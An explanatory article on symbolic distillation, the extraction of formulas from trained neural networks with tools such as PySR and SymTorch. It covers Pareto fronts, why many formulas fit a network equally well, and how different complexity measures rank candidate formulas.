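# Choosing among formulas that fit a trained neural network equally well

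## How a formula is extracted from a trained network

Symbolic distillation replaces a trained neural network, or one part of it, with a short mathematical formula. A neural network is also a mathematical function, but it has thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights so that the network's outputs match a collection of examples. The resulting function may predict very well and still be unreadable. A person can read a formula like F = ma, compare it with known theory and work out by hand what happens when one of the quantities doubles. Physicists and astronomers have used distillation mainly to turn networks trained on simulations or measurements into candidate laws. Others use it to study what a network has learned.

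### Symbolic regression

Distillation relies on an older technique called symbolic regression, which searches over mathematical expressions, including their structure and constants, for one that fits given inputs and outputs. In ordinary regression, the user chooses the form of the expression. Someone who fits the line y = ax + b has already decided that the answer is a line, and the computer only finds a and b. Symbolic regression makes the form itself part of the search, as Desmond (2025) explains in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*. The search space is therefore far larger, and it is not continuous. A program can change a constant from 2.1 to 2.2 and see whether the fit improves, but it can't turn a plus sign into a cosine in small steps.

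Scientists fitted formulas to data by hand for centuries. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) cites Kepler, who found his third law of planetary motion in thirty years of Tycho Brahe's observations, and Planck, who fitted his radiation law to data rather than deriving it from first principles. Programs that automate this work date from the 1970s and 1980s. One of them, BACON, rediscovered simple physical laws from idealised data. A later program, Eureqa, helped make the technique practical for noisy measurements. PySR, an open-source package that Cranmer first released in 2020, now does the same job.

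The user has to supply an operator set, the functions and operations from which the search may build formulas. According to PySR's *API Reference*, the default set contains only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. A search with that set cannot return a cosine, even if a cosine would fit well.

### From data to a network

Symbolic distillation fits a formula to the outputs of a trained network or one of its components. The present practice goes back to Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*. They built networks from parts with distinct roles, trained them on simulated particles moving under known forces, and used Eureqa to fit a formula to each part. They then replaced the parts with the formulas and readjusted the constants on the original data, because small errors in several fitted formulas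 add up. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) turned the procedure into a package for PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, and uses PySR to search for formulas.

A distillation with this software goes as follows:

1. The user chooses what to distil, either the network as a whole or a component inside it.
2. The user runs the network on a query set, the inputs that will produce the data for the search.
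3. The software records what goes into the chosen part and what comes out.
4. PySR looks for formulas that reproduce the recorded outputs from the recorded inputs.
5. If the user wishes, the software swaps one of the formulas into the network, and the rest of the network can go on training around it.

Where the chosen part has several outputs, each output gets its own search, so a component with three outputs ends up with three formulas.

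A network gives an output for any input, so the query set can be chosen freely, whereas a scientist working from measurements has only the measured points. Cranmer and colleagues drew random samples from the training data. In their own version of the particle experiment, Tan and colleagues used 5,000 random examples from data held back from training. They also tried a case where measurements were scarce, training a network on ten data points with a penalty for violating the known physical equation. The network could then generate more points for the search. A query set can also cover just the neighbourhood of a single input, to explain how the network behaves there. In every case, the search tests agreement between formula and network only on the inputs in the query set, so the formula is an extrapolation for any other input.

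### What the formula is a formula of

A distilled formula may describe the output of a whole network, the output of one component, or the original data. A good formula for one of these can be a poor one for another.

SymTorch can fit formulas to the inputs and outputs of any function that a program can call, including a whole network, without using its internal workings. Tan and colleagues did this with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model. They had it add pairs of three-digit numbers and fitted formulas to its answers, including the wrong ones, rather than to the correct sums.

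Researchers can also fit a formula to one component of a network instead of the whole. Cranmer and colleagues did this with particle networks that contain an edge model, which takes two particles and produces a list of numbers called a message. The network adds up the messages that arrive at each particle, and a node model converts the total into an acceleration. The researchers fitted formulas to the edge model, hoping to find the force between two particles. Some of their networks had messages of 100 numbers. In two of those versions, they added a penalty during training that pushed the network towards using only a few of the numbers, then fitted a formula to the most significant one.

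Working on components makes the search much smaller. Suppose the edge model and the node model each have a billion possible formulas. A search on the raw data would have to consider every pairing, or 10¹⁸ combinations. Recording the two parts separately reduces this to two lists of a billion. However, nobody has measured what each component should produce. Training compares only the final accelerations with the true ones, so the edge model can encode the force in any form that the node model can decode. Cranmer and colleagues showed that if the message has as many numbers as the force has dimensions, and the network predicts the accelerations correctly, the message is a linear transformation of the true force. A formula for one number in the message may therefore mix the horizontal and vertical parts of the force, with constants that have no physical meaning.

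The remaining target, the original data, needs no network at all. Fitting it is plain symbolic regression.

Fidelity is how closely a formula reproduces the network's outputs, as opposed to the true values. A common measure is the average of (g(x) − f(x))² over the query set, where f(x) is the network's output for an input x and g(x) is the formula's. Because this measure doesn't include the true values, a formula can score very well by reproducing the network's errors.

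SymTorch's *SymbolicModel Demo* shows the difference on a toy problem. It trains a small network on noisy data from the function x₀² + 3 sin(x₄) − 4. When the search runs directly on that function, without the network or noise, it recovers the function with an error of about 10⁻¹⁴. For the network, the demo prints two lists of results, and the formula selected in one of them is x₀ sin(x₀) + 2.636 sin(x₄) − 3.764. Over the demo's inputs, this formula is closer to the network than the true function is, but it describes the data less accurately than the true function does.

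### Formulas as trees

A search program needs to measure formulas and alter them mechanically, so it stores each one as an expression tree, with operators at the branching points and variables or constants at the leaves. PySR's *Discover Mathematical Laws from Data*, the home page of the package's documentation, has a worked example with data from the function 2.5382 cos(x₃) + x₀² − 0.5. One of the formulas that the search returns, with its constant rounded, is x₀ × x₀ + cos(x₃) × 2.46. As a tree it looks like this:

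```
              +
           /     \
         ×         ×
        / \       / \
      x0   x0   cos  2.46
                 |
                 x3
```

The leaves are x₀, x₀ again, x₃ and 2.46. The operators are one plus sign, two multiplication signs and one cosine, so the tree has eight nodes. The node count, or the number of operators, variables and constants in the tree, is the most common measure of a formula's complexity. It is also the default in PySR, although users can give some nodes more weight than others. The count depends on which operators are allowed. Squaring x₀ takes three nodes here because the example allows multiplication but has no squaring operator.

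### The search

PySR searches for formulas by a process modelled on natural selection. It starts with several separate populations of random formulas, currently 31 populations of 27 by default. Within a population, it draws a random group, usually takes the fittest member, and makes an altered copy. A mutation changes one part of the formula's tree, for example by turning a plus sign into a multiplication sign, shifting a constant slightly, or deleting a branch. A crossover takes two formulas and swaps a branch of one with a branch of the other. The new formula replaces the oldest member of the population instead of the weakest, a rule Cranmer adopted to keep a population from settling too soon on one kind of formula. From time to time, PySR simplifies the formulas algebraically and tunes their constants with a numerical optimiser, and some formulas migrate to other populations. Throughout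 the run, it records the most accurate formula found so far at each complexity.

Tuning the constants matters because a formula with the right structure but the wrong constants can fit badly and die out before a mutation repairs it. Simplification has to be occasional. Cranmer gives the example of x × x − x × x, which equals zero but which a single mutation can turn into x × x − x × y. Simplifying after every step would reduce the expression to zero before that mutation could happen.

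PySR bases a formula's fitness on its accuracy, but also penalises formulas whose level of complexity has become common in the population, so that both short and long formulas remain. Every stage involves chance, so two runs on identical data can return different formulas unless the user fixes the random seed and turns off parallel processing.

### A list instead of an answer

The outcome of the search is a set of candidates of different lengths. Suppose that a network component takes a mass m and a distance r, and that a search has produced these five formulas (the numbers are invented):

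| Formula | Node count | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 × m | 3 | 0.30 |
| m / r | 3 | 0.20 |
| m / (r × r) | 5 | 0.040 |
| (1.02 × m) / (r × r + 0.1) | 9 | 0.038 |

The formula 0.9 × m is eliminated because m / r has the same number of nodes and a smaller error. The other four candidates make up the Pareto front. A candidate is on the front if no other candidate matches or beats it on both simplicity and accuracy and beats it on at least one. Going down the front, each formula has more nodes and a smaller error than the one before.

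Most people would probably choose m / (r × r) from this table, judging that a drop in error from 0.040 to 0.038 is not worth four more nodes. That judgement goes beyond the front's criteria. Desmond says that all the formulas on the front are the best by those criteria, so choosing among them takes a further rule.

Real fronts are longer and the choices less obvious. For one number in the messages of a network trained on an inverse-square force, Tan and colleagues list eleven candidates, with complexities from 1 to 20. The two most complex have errors of 0.0128 and 0.0125. In the SymTorch demo, the list that contains the x₀ sin(x₀) formula has fifteen entries. PySR automatically selects that formula, at complexity 17, using a score that weighs each drop in error against the added complexity (the demo counts a constant as two and a sine as three). The most complex entry, at 28, has an error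 about a third smaller. To show how to put a formula into the network, the demo uses a different entry, 0.817x₀² + 2.251x₄ − 3.649, which has complexity 14 and contains no sine. A paper usually reports one formula from such a list, and a reader who sees only that formula cannot tell how its error and complexity compare with those of the others.

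## Why many formulas fit the same network

A Pareto front leaves out many formulas that fit a network well, including any that is only slightly less accurate than another of the same complexity. These ties and near-ties arise mainly because the same function can be written in several ways, different functions can agree on the query set, a network's internals can vary without changing its outputs, and training can produce different networks of equal accuracy. Querying the network on more inputs breaks some of these ties, but others would remain after any number of queries.

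### The same function written differently

The formulas θx and x/θ, where θ is a constant that the search tunes, can represent the same functions as long as θ is not zero. For example, 4x equals x/0.25. After tuning, both formulas give the same output for every input, and both have three nodes, so neither accuracy nor node count separates them. The formulas tan x and sin x / cos x are also equal, but the first has two nodes and the second has five, so node count separates them if the operator set includes tangent.

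Duplicates like these are very common. In *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression*, Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2022) generated every formula in one variable with up to ten nodes, using addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, reciprocals and powers. They obtained 5.2 million valid trees but only 134,234 distinct functions, or about 39 trees per function. Some duplicates differ only in the order of their terms, such as x + θ and θ + x. Others are factorised and expanded forms of the same polynomial. Constants create more duplicates. For example, θ₁ + θ₂ + x describes the same functions as θ + x, and e^θ × x and θ² × x both multiply x by a constant that cannot be negative.

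Rewriting a function can change its apparent complexity. *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression* (Kahlmeyer, Giesen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of x⁴ + x³. If squaring is available as an operator, the expression tree for x⁴ + x³ has five operators, while the tree for the equivalent x²(x² + x) has four.

More queries cannot separate two formulas for the same function, because the formulas agree on every input. Algebra can often show that they are equal, but no program can do this in every case once the operator set is rich enough. Two expressions A and B are equal exactly when A − B is zero everywhere, so a general test for equality would also be a general test for zero. Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no algorithm can test for zero correctly on every expression in one real variable built from the rational numbers, π and the natural logarithm of 2, using addition,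 subtraction, multiplication, the exponential, the sine, the absolute value, and putting one function inside another.

The sine matters because sin(πx) is zero exactly where x is a whole number. This lets us translate an equation about whole numbers into an expression E that is negative somewhere exactly if the equation has a solution. No algorithm can decide, for all equations of this kind, whether a solution exists. The absolute value turns this into a question about zero, because |E| − E is zero everywhere exactly if E is never negative. Mathematicians later proved versions of the theorem that don't use the exponential.

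The theorem rules out a method that can decide whether any two expressions are equal, but particular identities, such as tan x = sin x / cos x, can still be proved. The theorem doesn't apply to formulas built only from PySR's four default operators. If the constants are rational, a program can compare two such formulas by multiplying everything out and checking the coefficients.

Bartlett and colleagues searched for duplicate formulas using SymPy, a software library for algebra, and a set of replacement patterns, repeating the process until they found no new duplicates. If they missed one, their program only fitted the same function twice. A missed duplicate matters more to someone reading a list of candidates, who may mistake two forms of the same function for rival explanations.

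### Different functions that agree on the query set

The function x − x³/6 is the first two terms of the power series for sin x. The next term, x⁵/120, is tiny for small x but grows quickly as x increases.

| x | sin x | x − x³/6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4794 | 0.4792 | 0.0003 |
| 1 | 0.8415 | 0.8333 | 0.0081 |
| 3 | 0.1411 | −1.5000 | 1.6411 |

The functions sin(x) and x − x³/6 differ by at most about 0.00026 when x is between −0.5 and 0.5. If every query falls in that range, a search without sine among its operators could report the polynomial with a very small error.

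Unlike the duplicates above, these are different functions, so querying the network at the right input can distinguish them. At x = 3 they differ by about 1.64. But if the network's training data also stopped at 0.5, the network is extrapolating there too. Cranmer and colleagues note that networks built with ReLU, a common component that replaces negative numbers with zero, typically extrapolate in straight lines. A network that followed the sine up to 0.5 and then continued in a straight line at the same slope would output about 2.7 at x = 3, which is not close to either formula's value. The extra query would show how the network extrapolates, but not which formula is better within the range of the training data.

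Unlike measurements, a network's outputs contain no noise. The same input always gives the same output, so a difference of 0.00026 is detectable in principle. But the network only approximates the function behind its training data. If its error is around 0.01, both formulas miss its outputs by roughly that much, and the one that fits better may just happen to match more of the network's errors.

The spacing of the queries matters as well as their number. Adding sin(πx) to a formula does not change its value at any whole number, so queries at 1, 2, 3 and so on cannot reveal the extra term, however many there are, although a single query at 0.5 would.

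Two formulas sometimes agree well beyond the data used to fit them. Kahlmeyer and colleagues fitted two formulas to data from a damped pendulum, whose swings gradually die away. One is e^(−x) cos(6x). The other is a sum of five cosines, from cos(4x) to cos(8x), multiplied in that order by 0.06, 0.13, 0.30, 0.23 and 0.08.

They report that both formulas generalise well outside the training data, in a plot that runs from x = 0 to x = 3. The product can be interpreted physically as an oscillation multiplied by a decay, but the sum of cosines has no physical interpretation. The two formulas diverge at larger x. All five cosines repeat every 2π, so at x = 2π (about 6.3) the sum returns to its starting value of 0.80, while the product has shrunk to about 0.002. Querying the network there would distinguish between them, if the network still behaved like the pendulum. Scientists who work with measurements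 may not have this option. Bartlett and colleagues found about 40 formulas that describe data on the expansion of the universe more concisely than the standard equation, and nobody can request data outside the observed range.

Two formulas can also have the same average error without agreeing on any query. *Diversified Residual Symbolic Regression* (2026) points out that expressions with similar accuracy often leave different patterns of error across the data points. Suppose one formula differs from the network's output by 0.1 on every query, while another matches it exactly on 99 queries out of 100 and differs by 1 on the last. Both have a mean squared error of 0.01. More queries of the same kind would not break the tie, but a plot of the individual errors would show the difference.

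### Freedom inside the network

Even if queries revealed a network's output for every possible input, the formulas for its components could still vary, because different components can combine to produce the same outputs. Cranmer and colleagues worked out how much the components can vary in their particle networks, in which an edge model sends messages to a node model.

We ignore mass for now, so that force equals acceleration, and assume that the network predicts perfectly for any number of particles. Let f₁, f₂, … be the true forces on one particle from its neighbours, e₁, e₂, … the corresponding messages, and N the node model.

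1. Forces add up. The node model receives the sum of the messages and has to output the sum of the forces, so N(e₁ + e₂ + …) = f₁ + f₂ + …
2. The network is also right when the particle has a single neighbour, so N(e₁) = f₁, N(e₂) = f₂ and so on.
3. Putting step 2 into step 1 gives N(e₁ + e₂ + …) = N(e₁) + N(e₂) + …
4. A continuous function with this property is linear. The node model therefore multiplies each message by a matrix A, and f₁ = Ae₁.
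5. If the message has as many numbers as the force has dimensions, and the forces can point in any direction, A has an inverse. Then e₁ = A⁻¹f₁, which makes the message a linear transformation of the true force.

Training does not determine A. In two dimensions, one network might send the horizontal and vertical forces as its message. Another might send their sum and difference, and its node model would recover the original forces from these. Both networks would predict the same accelerations for every input.

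Two published formulas for the same spring force show the effect. In the same notation, and without some very small constants, Cranmer and colleagues obtained (1 − 1/r)(0.60Δx + 1.36Δy) from one of their networks, where r is the distance between the particles and Δx and Δy are its horizontal and vertical parts. Tan and colleagues obtained (1 − 1/r)(1.86Δx + 0.89Δy) from their own network. Both formulas contain the factor 1 − 1/r, as does the true force. The other coefficients differ because they depend on the A that each network happened to learn.

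The node model also receives the properties of the particle that the forces act on, so A can depend on them. This matters once mass is included. Let m₁ be the mass of the receiving particle and m₂ the mass of the other one, and take a gravity-like force of m₁m₂/r². The edge model can output this force and leave the node model to divide by m₁. Or it can output the acceleration, m₂/r², and the node model only passes on the total. Both give identical predictions. Tan and colleagues found that m₁ was missing from their formulas for the 1/r and 1/r² forces, and they attribute this to the edge model outputting accelerations. Someone who took the message for a force would wrongly conclude that the force doesn't depend on the receiver's mass. The spring formula of Tan and colleagues has no m₁ either, but that message does correspond to the force, because a spring's force doesn't depend on mass and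 the resulting acceleration does.

Different energy formulas can similarly describe the same motion. Cranmer and colleagues also trained networks to output a system's energy and derived the motion from how that energy changes with position and momentum. Adding a term that depends only on fixed properties, such as charge, does not change the motion. For two particles with charges q₁ and q₂, the search returned 0.0019q₁q₂/r − 0.0112 − 0.00143q₁ − 0.00112q₁q₂, in which only the first term affects how the particles move.

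A network has more ways to encode the force when its messages contain more numbers than they need. On springs in two dimensions, the prediction error was 0.047 for a network with 100-number messages, 0.046 for one with two-number messages, and 0.045 for one with 100-number messages and a penalty on large messages. Cranmer and colleagues then tried to express the two most variable numbers in each network's messages as combinations of the true forces. The fit, measured by R² (1 is a perfect match), was 1.000 for the two restricted networks and 0.032 for the unrestricted one. The unrestricted messages must still contain the force, since the node model recovers it, but it can be spread over many numbers and mixed with content that the node model ignores. The search for a force law succeeded only on the two restricted networks.

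When a network learns its own variables, the formulas that fit it also depend on which variables it learns. Suppose a system has two quantities, a and b, that decay independently, with a changing at the rate −a and b at the rate −2b. A network trained on indirect measurements might represent the system by the sum s = a + b and the difference d = a − b, which carry the same information. In these variables, s changes at the rate −1.5s + 0.5d, and d at the rate 0.5s − 1.5d. These equations are correct, but they make two independent processes look like interacting ones. Tan and colleagues had the same problem with the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos. Their distilled equations differ from the textbook ones partly because the network learned its own coordinates.

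More queries don't resolve any of this. They show exactly which messages the edge model sends, but not which transformation of those messages is the physical force. A designer can remove this freedom beforehand by hand-building the node model to add up the messages and divide by the mass. Step 2 then requires each message to equal the force. Without such a restriction, choosing among the versions takes outside knowledge or a preference, such as one for the variables that give the shortest equations. Researchers who explain networks by tracing circuits, the internal parts that carry out a task, also find explanations that are not unique.

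### Retrained networks and the Rashomon set

Training usually starts from random weights, so a second run on the same data generally produces a different function. The two networks may be equally accurate on average and still disagree on individual inputs, so a formula can fit one better than the other. Querying the networks further would give a better description of each, but it would take new measurements to show which is closer to the truth where they disagree.

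Many different models can have about the same accuracy. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021), a comment on Breiman's paper, reports that over the past decade the effect had grown stronger as models became more accurate, even though a model that imitates nature well enough might be expected to reproduce its inner workings. It also reports that the effect is stronger in flexible families of models than in simple ones.

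Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as all models whose error on the training data lies within a chosen tolerance of the best one. If F is the collection of models under consideration, L(f) is the average error of model f, f* is the model with the smallest error and ε is the tolerance, then

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }.

The definition in *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) instead compares each model's error on validation data, which the models have not seen in training, with that of a reference model. Validation data suits retrained networks better because large networks can all fit their training data closely and still differ on new inputs.

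The definition also applies to formulas, where F is the set of formulas that the search may build and L measures how far each one is from the network's outputs. In the invented example with a mass and a distance, m / (r × r) had an error of 0.040 and the nine-node formula had the smallest error, 0.038. With a tolerance of 0.001, only the nine-node formula is in the Rashomon set, while a tolerance of 0.005 admits both. Complexity is not part of the definition, so raising the tolerance to 0.3 also admits 0.9 × m, even though it is not on the Pareto front.

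Cranmer and colleagues compared formulas that predict how much more matter there is around a halo, a clump of dark matter, than on average. Two of them performed almost equally well using different variables. A formula scientists had designed by hand used the masses of neighbouring halos and had an average error of 0.121. A formula distilled from a network without access to mass used their speeds instead and had an error of 0.120. Cranmer and colleagues suggest that speed can stand in for mass because heavier objects accelerate nearby matter more strongly. A third formula, distilled from a network that did have the masses, had a lower error of 0.088.

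Retraining doesn't always change the formula. When Cranmer and colleagues left out the densest 20% of the halos and trained a new network on the rest, they obtained a formula of the same form as the third one. Its constants changed only slightly. One exponent, for example, went from 20.3 to 21.3. This is better evidence for the form of the formula than any number of queries to the first network, although it is a single repetition on a subset of the same data.

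### Why a simple formula is often among the candidates

A large Rashomon set makes it harder to say which model is right, but it also makes it more likely that at least one accurate model is simple. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains this using distances between functions. Suppose the set contains a complicated model and every function within some distance δ of it, and that simple functions can approximate complicated ones to within δ. Then at least one simple function lies within δ of the complicated model, so it is in the Rashomon set too. If the set contains several such regions that don't overlap, it contains several simple functions.

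The conclusion depends on both assumptions. If the set is large but consists of scattered models with poor ones in between, it may contain no region of radius δ. If the simple formulas lack a needed operator, they may not approximate the complicated model closely enough.

Measuring the Rashomon set directly is often impractical. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests running several very different learning methods on the same data. If they perform about equally well, the set is probably large. Semenova and colleagues report experiments that support this rule of thumb. When the set was large, most methods performed similarly, and simple, accurate models also existed. Their experiments used standard classification and regression data, not the outputs of trained networks.

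Much of the effect comes from noise. Rudin explains that noisy data push people towards simpler classes of models, in which a larger share look about equally good. She adds that the effect may be weaker for problems without noise. A network's outputs have no noise, so the argument gives less reason to expect a short formula for a particular network than for the noisy measurements it was trained on.

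The argument also doesn't identify the right formula among the simple ones. Suppose again that a network closely follows the sine between −0.5 and 0.5, and that a user accepts any formula that stays within 0.03 of the sine over this range. The formulas sin x, x − x³/6 and x all qualify, since even x is never off by more than about 0.021. The simplest of the three is x, which has a single node. But if x is the angle of a pendulum, the force that pulls the pendulum back is proportional to sin x, and x is only the approximation that physicists use for small swings.

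## Ways of measuring a formula's complexity

Desmond points out that changing the definition of complexity can change which formulas are on the Pareto front, and calls the usual definitions largely arbitrary. Structural measures depend on the expression tree, for example on its number of nodes. Behavioural measures depend on how the formula's output changes with its inputs, for example on how far it departs from a straight line. Some measures combine the two.

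A complexity measure affects which formulas are on the Pareto front only through how it ranks them. If it gives three formulas the values 2, 3 and 10, replacing these with 4, 9 and 100 leaves the same formulas on the front.

### Counting the parts

Node count measures a formula's length and treats all operators alike. By this measure, sin x (two nodes) is simpler than x × x (three nodes), although x × x needs only arithmetic.

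A complexity measure can give some operators more weight than others. If every node counts as 1, sin x has a complexity of 2 and x × x has a complexity of 3. In the default settings that Tan and colleagues chose for SymTorch, a sine or an exponential counts as 3 and the other operators still count as 1. This raises the complexity of sin x to 4 and leaves x × x at 3, so their order reverses. If a sine counted as 2, they would tie.

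Node counts from searches with different operator sets are not directly comparable. SymTorch's default set has addition, multiplication, reciprocal, sine and exponential, but no division or subtraction. The formula m / (r × r) has five nodes if division is available. Without division, it becomes m times the reciprocal of r × r, which has six. Without subtraction, a − b becomes a + (−1) × b and grows from three nodes to five.

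The number of free constants measures how much of a formula the search can adjust to fit the data. In the invented example with a mass and a distance, m / (r × r) has no free constants and (1.02 × m) / (r × r + 0.1) has two. This count ignores the rest of the formula, so a long formula without constants scores zero. It also treats all constants as equally flexible, although θ only sets the slope in θx and sets how fast the formula oscillates in sin(θx). For almost any set of query points, some value of θ brings sin(θx) as close as you like to any targets between −1 and 1.

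### Measuring how deeply a formula is nested

The formulas sin(x₁) + sin(x₂) and sin(sin(x₁ + x₂)) contain the same parts in a different arrangement:

```
        +                  sin
      /   \                 |
    sin   sin              sin
     |     |                |
     x1    x2               +
                           / \
                         x1   x2
```

Each formula has five nodes and a total complexity of 9 using the values SymTorch assigns to operators. But the sum is easier to analyse, because the effect of x₁ on the output doesn't depend on x₂.

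Tree depth is the number of levels from the top of the tree to its lowest leaf. It is 3 for the sum and 4 for the nested formula. Depth depends only on the longest branch, so a formula with one deep branch can score the same as one in which every branch is deep.

Another measure adds up the sizes of all subtrees, where a subtree consists of a node and everything below it. Kommenda (2018), in *Local Optimization and Complexity Control for Symbolic Regression*, notes that Smits and Kotanchek call this expressional complexity, while other researchers call it visitation length. For the sum of two sines, the plus sign has a subtree of five nodes, each sine has one of two, and each variable has one of one:

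5 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 11.

For the nested formula, the subtrees have five, four, three, one and one nodes, which add up to 14.

Each node belongs to its own subtree and to the subtree of every node above it, so the sum equals the total of the nodes' levels, counting the top as level 1. For the nested formula, this is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 14. Extra nodes and deeper nesting both raise the score, but the kind of operator doesn't affect it.

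Kommenda, Beham and colleagues (2021), in *Complexity Measures for Multi-Objective Symbolic Regression*, wanted a measure that reflects the operators as well as their position. They compare e^(sin √x) with 7x² + 3x + 5. The exponential formula has four nodes and a subtree sum of 10. The polynomial has nine nodes and a subtree sum of 23 in their tree, where one plus sign joins all three terms. (It has ten nodes if a plus sign can take only two arguments.) Node count and subtree sum both rank the polynomial as more complex, although most people would find it easier to understand.

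Their recursive measure starts at the leaves and works upwards. In these rules, c stands for the complexity of an argument:

| Node | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Constant | 1 |
| Variable | 2 |
| + or − | the arguments' complexities added together |
| × or ÷ | c + 1 for each argument, multiplied together |
| Square | c² |
| Square root | c³ |
| sin, cos, tan, exp, log | 2 to the power c |

For the polynomial, x² has complexity 2² = 4, so 7x² has (1 + 1) × (4 + 1) = 10. The term 3x has (1 + 1) × (2 + 1) = 6, and the constant 5 has 1, for a total of 17. For e^(sin √x), the square root has 2³ = 8, the sine has 2⁸ = 256, and the exponential has 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. The paper prints 65,536 for this formula, which doesn't follow from its rules. Kommenda's thesis gives the larger value.

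The sum of two sines scores 4 + 4 = 8. The nested formula scores 4 for x₁ + x₂, 16 after the first sine and 65,536 after the second. Kommenda intended only a rough estimate that steers the search towards simple formulas and keeps functions such as sine near the leaves, so a score 8,000 times higher doesn't mean that a formula is 8,000 times harder to understand. Constants count as 1 because, if they counted as zero, the search could add any number of them without raising the score.

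### Measuring behaviour

*Order of nonlinearity as a complexity measure* (Vladislavleva, Smits and den Hertog, 2009) measures a formula's complexity by the smallest degree of polynomial that approximates it to a chosen precision. A straight line has order 1, and a formula that bends more has a higher order, however short it is.

A program calculates a formula's order node by node. In Kommenda's summary of some of the rules, a constant has order 0, a variable has order 1, a sum takes the highest order among its terms, and a product adds the orders of its factors. The definition also approximates the output of a subtree with a Chebyshev polynomial, a type suited to approximation over a fixed range, and uses that polynomial's degree. These approximations make the measure slower to calculate than a node count.

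Order of nonlinearity can reverse the ranking that node count gives. The formula x + y + z + w has more nodes than x × x × x (seven versus five) but a lower order of nonlinearity (1 versus 3). The table compares both pairs of formulas, with sums and products built up from left to right.

| Formula | Nodes | Depth | Subtree sum | Recursive measure | Order of nonlinearity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
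| sin(x₁) + sin(x₂) | 5 | 3 | 11 | 8 | depends on range and precision |
| sin(sin(x₁ + x₂)) | 5 | 4 | 14 | 65,536 | depends on range and precision |
| x + y + z + w | 7 | 4 | 19 | 8 | 1 |
| x × x × x | 5 | 3 | 11 | 30 | 3 |

The order of sin x depends on the range of x and the acceptable error. Between −0.5 and 0.5 the sine is almost straight, so if an error of 0.03 is acceptable, a straight line is enough and the order is 1. The order rises to 3 if the error must stay below 0.001, and to 5 if the error must stay below 0.00001. For x between −3 and 3, even an error of 0.03 requires order 5.

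The choice of complexity measure can change which formulas are on the Pareto front. Suppose a network follows the sine closely between −0.5 and 0.5, and the candidates are x, x − x³/6 and sin x. By node count, the polynomial is not on the front, because it has nine nodes and sin x is more accurate with only two. By order of nonlinearity with a precision of 0.00001, the candidates have orders 1, 3 and 5, and accuracy improves with each increase in order, so all three are on the front. The recursive measure gives 4 for the sine and 64 for the polynomial, so the polynomial is off the front again.

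Vanneschi and colleagues proposed a measure that needs only a formula's outputs. As Kommenda describes it, a program sorts the data by each input in turn, counts how often the output switches between rising and falling, and averages the counts. The result depends heavily on the data points. For example, sin(x) scores zero if every point lies at a multiple of π, because its value is zero at all of them. x³ also scores zero, the same as a straight line, because it never stops rising.

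How hard a formula is to analyse also depends on the task. In *Beyond Size-Based Metrics*, Kacprzyk and van der Schaar (2025) argue that the number of terms and the tree depth often fail to capture the difficulty of a specific task. They propose a measure for one such task, an analysis that perturbs a single input. For example, x × x × x × x × x has nine nodes and x × x + x has five, but the effect of doubling x is easier to describe for the longer formula. Its output always becomes 32 times as large, while the output of the shorter formula is multiplied by a factor that depends on x.

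### Whether the measure affects accuracy on new data

Kommenda and colleagues tested four complexity measures on nine problems, eight with known formulas and one with real-world data. The measures were node count, subtree sum, the number of times variables appear in a formula, and their own recursive measure. For each measure and problem, they ran a search 50 times with a limit of 100 nodes. From each front they took the formula that was most accurate on the training data and evaluated it on separate test data.

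On most problems, the choice of measure made no significant difference to accuracy on the training data. On the test data, the recursive measure did clearly best on one problem and clearly worst on two. These are the average test errors on those three problems, followed by the range of average lengths across all nine:

| | Variable appearances | Node count | Subtree sum | Recursive measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
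| Poly-10 | 0.457 | 0.558 | 0.510 | 0.301 |
| Vladislavleva-1 | 1.568 | 0.047 | 1.460 | 5.509 |
| Vladislavleva-2 | 0.112 | 0.023 | 0.019 | 0.823 |
| Average length in nodes | 86–97 | 21–61 | 23–59 | 47–86 |

The formula behind Poly-10 is a sum of products of ten variables, which the recursive measure penalises only moderately. Kommenda and colleagues suggest that the other two problems need complicated formulas that the search could not build under this measure. However, training errors on those problems were about as low as with the other measures, so the formulas fitted the training data but failed on new data. Test errors also varied widely between runs, which suggests that a few very bad formulas raised the averages.

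The experiment compared the most accurate formula on each front, which is also the most complex, but a person might choose a simpler one. Kommenda and colleagues used length to indicate how interpretable the formulas were, but didn't test this on readers. They acknowledge that length is only partly related to simplicity and interpretability.

Vladislavleva and colleagues found a clearer difference when they tested extrapolation. On all nine test problems, a search that balanced accuracy against order of nonlinearity produced formulas that extrapolated much better than those from a search using a size-based measure. When they switched between the two measures from one generation of the search to the next, they obtained formulas that were both compact and smooth.

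In distillation, though, a formula that extrapolates well to the true values need not follow the network beyond its training data.

### How simplification changes the score

Rewriting a formula can change its score on most of these measures. Tan and colleagues give the example of PySR replacing x + x + x with 3 × x. This reduces the node count from 5 to 3, the depth from 3 to 2 and the subtree sum from 11 to 5. It raises the number of constants from 0 to 1 and leaves the recursive measure at 6.

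Moving the brackets in a formula can change its measured complexity. Adding four variables from left to right, as in ((x + y) + z) + w, gives a depth of 4 and a subtree sum of 19. Adding them in pairs, as in (x + y) + (z + w), gives a depth of 3 and a subtree sum of 17. Both formulas have seven nodes.

A behavioural measure can also give equal formulas different values if a program calculates it from the tree. The expression x × x + x + (−1) × x × x equals x, which has order 1, but the rules for sums and products give it order 2 because they don't account for the squares cancelling. Counting how often the output rises and falls avoids this problem, since equal formulas have equal outputs.

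One remedy is to score each function by its shortest form. Desmond describes a version of this for description length, in which the exhaustive search scores both one representative of a function and its equivalent variants. But no program can always find the shortest form if the operator set is rich enough. Such a program would reduce every expression that equals zero to the single node 0, so it could decide whether any expression equals zero, which Richardson proved impossible.

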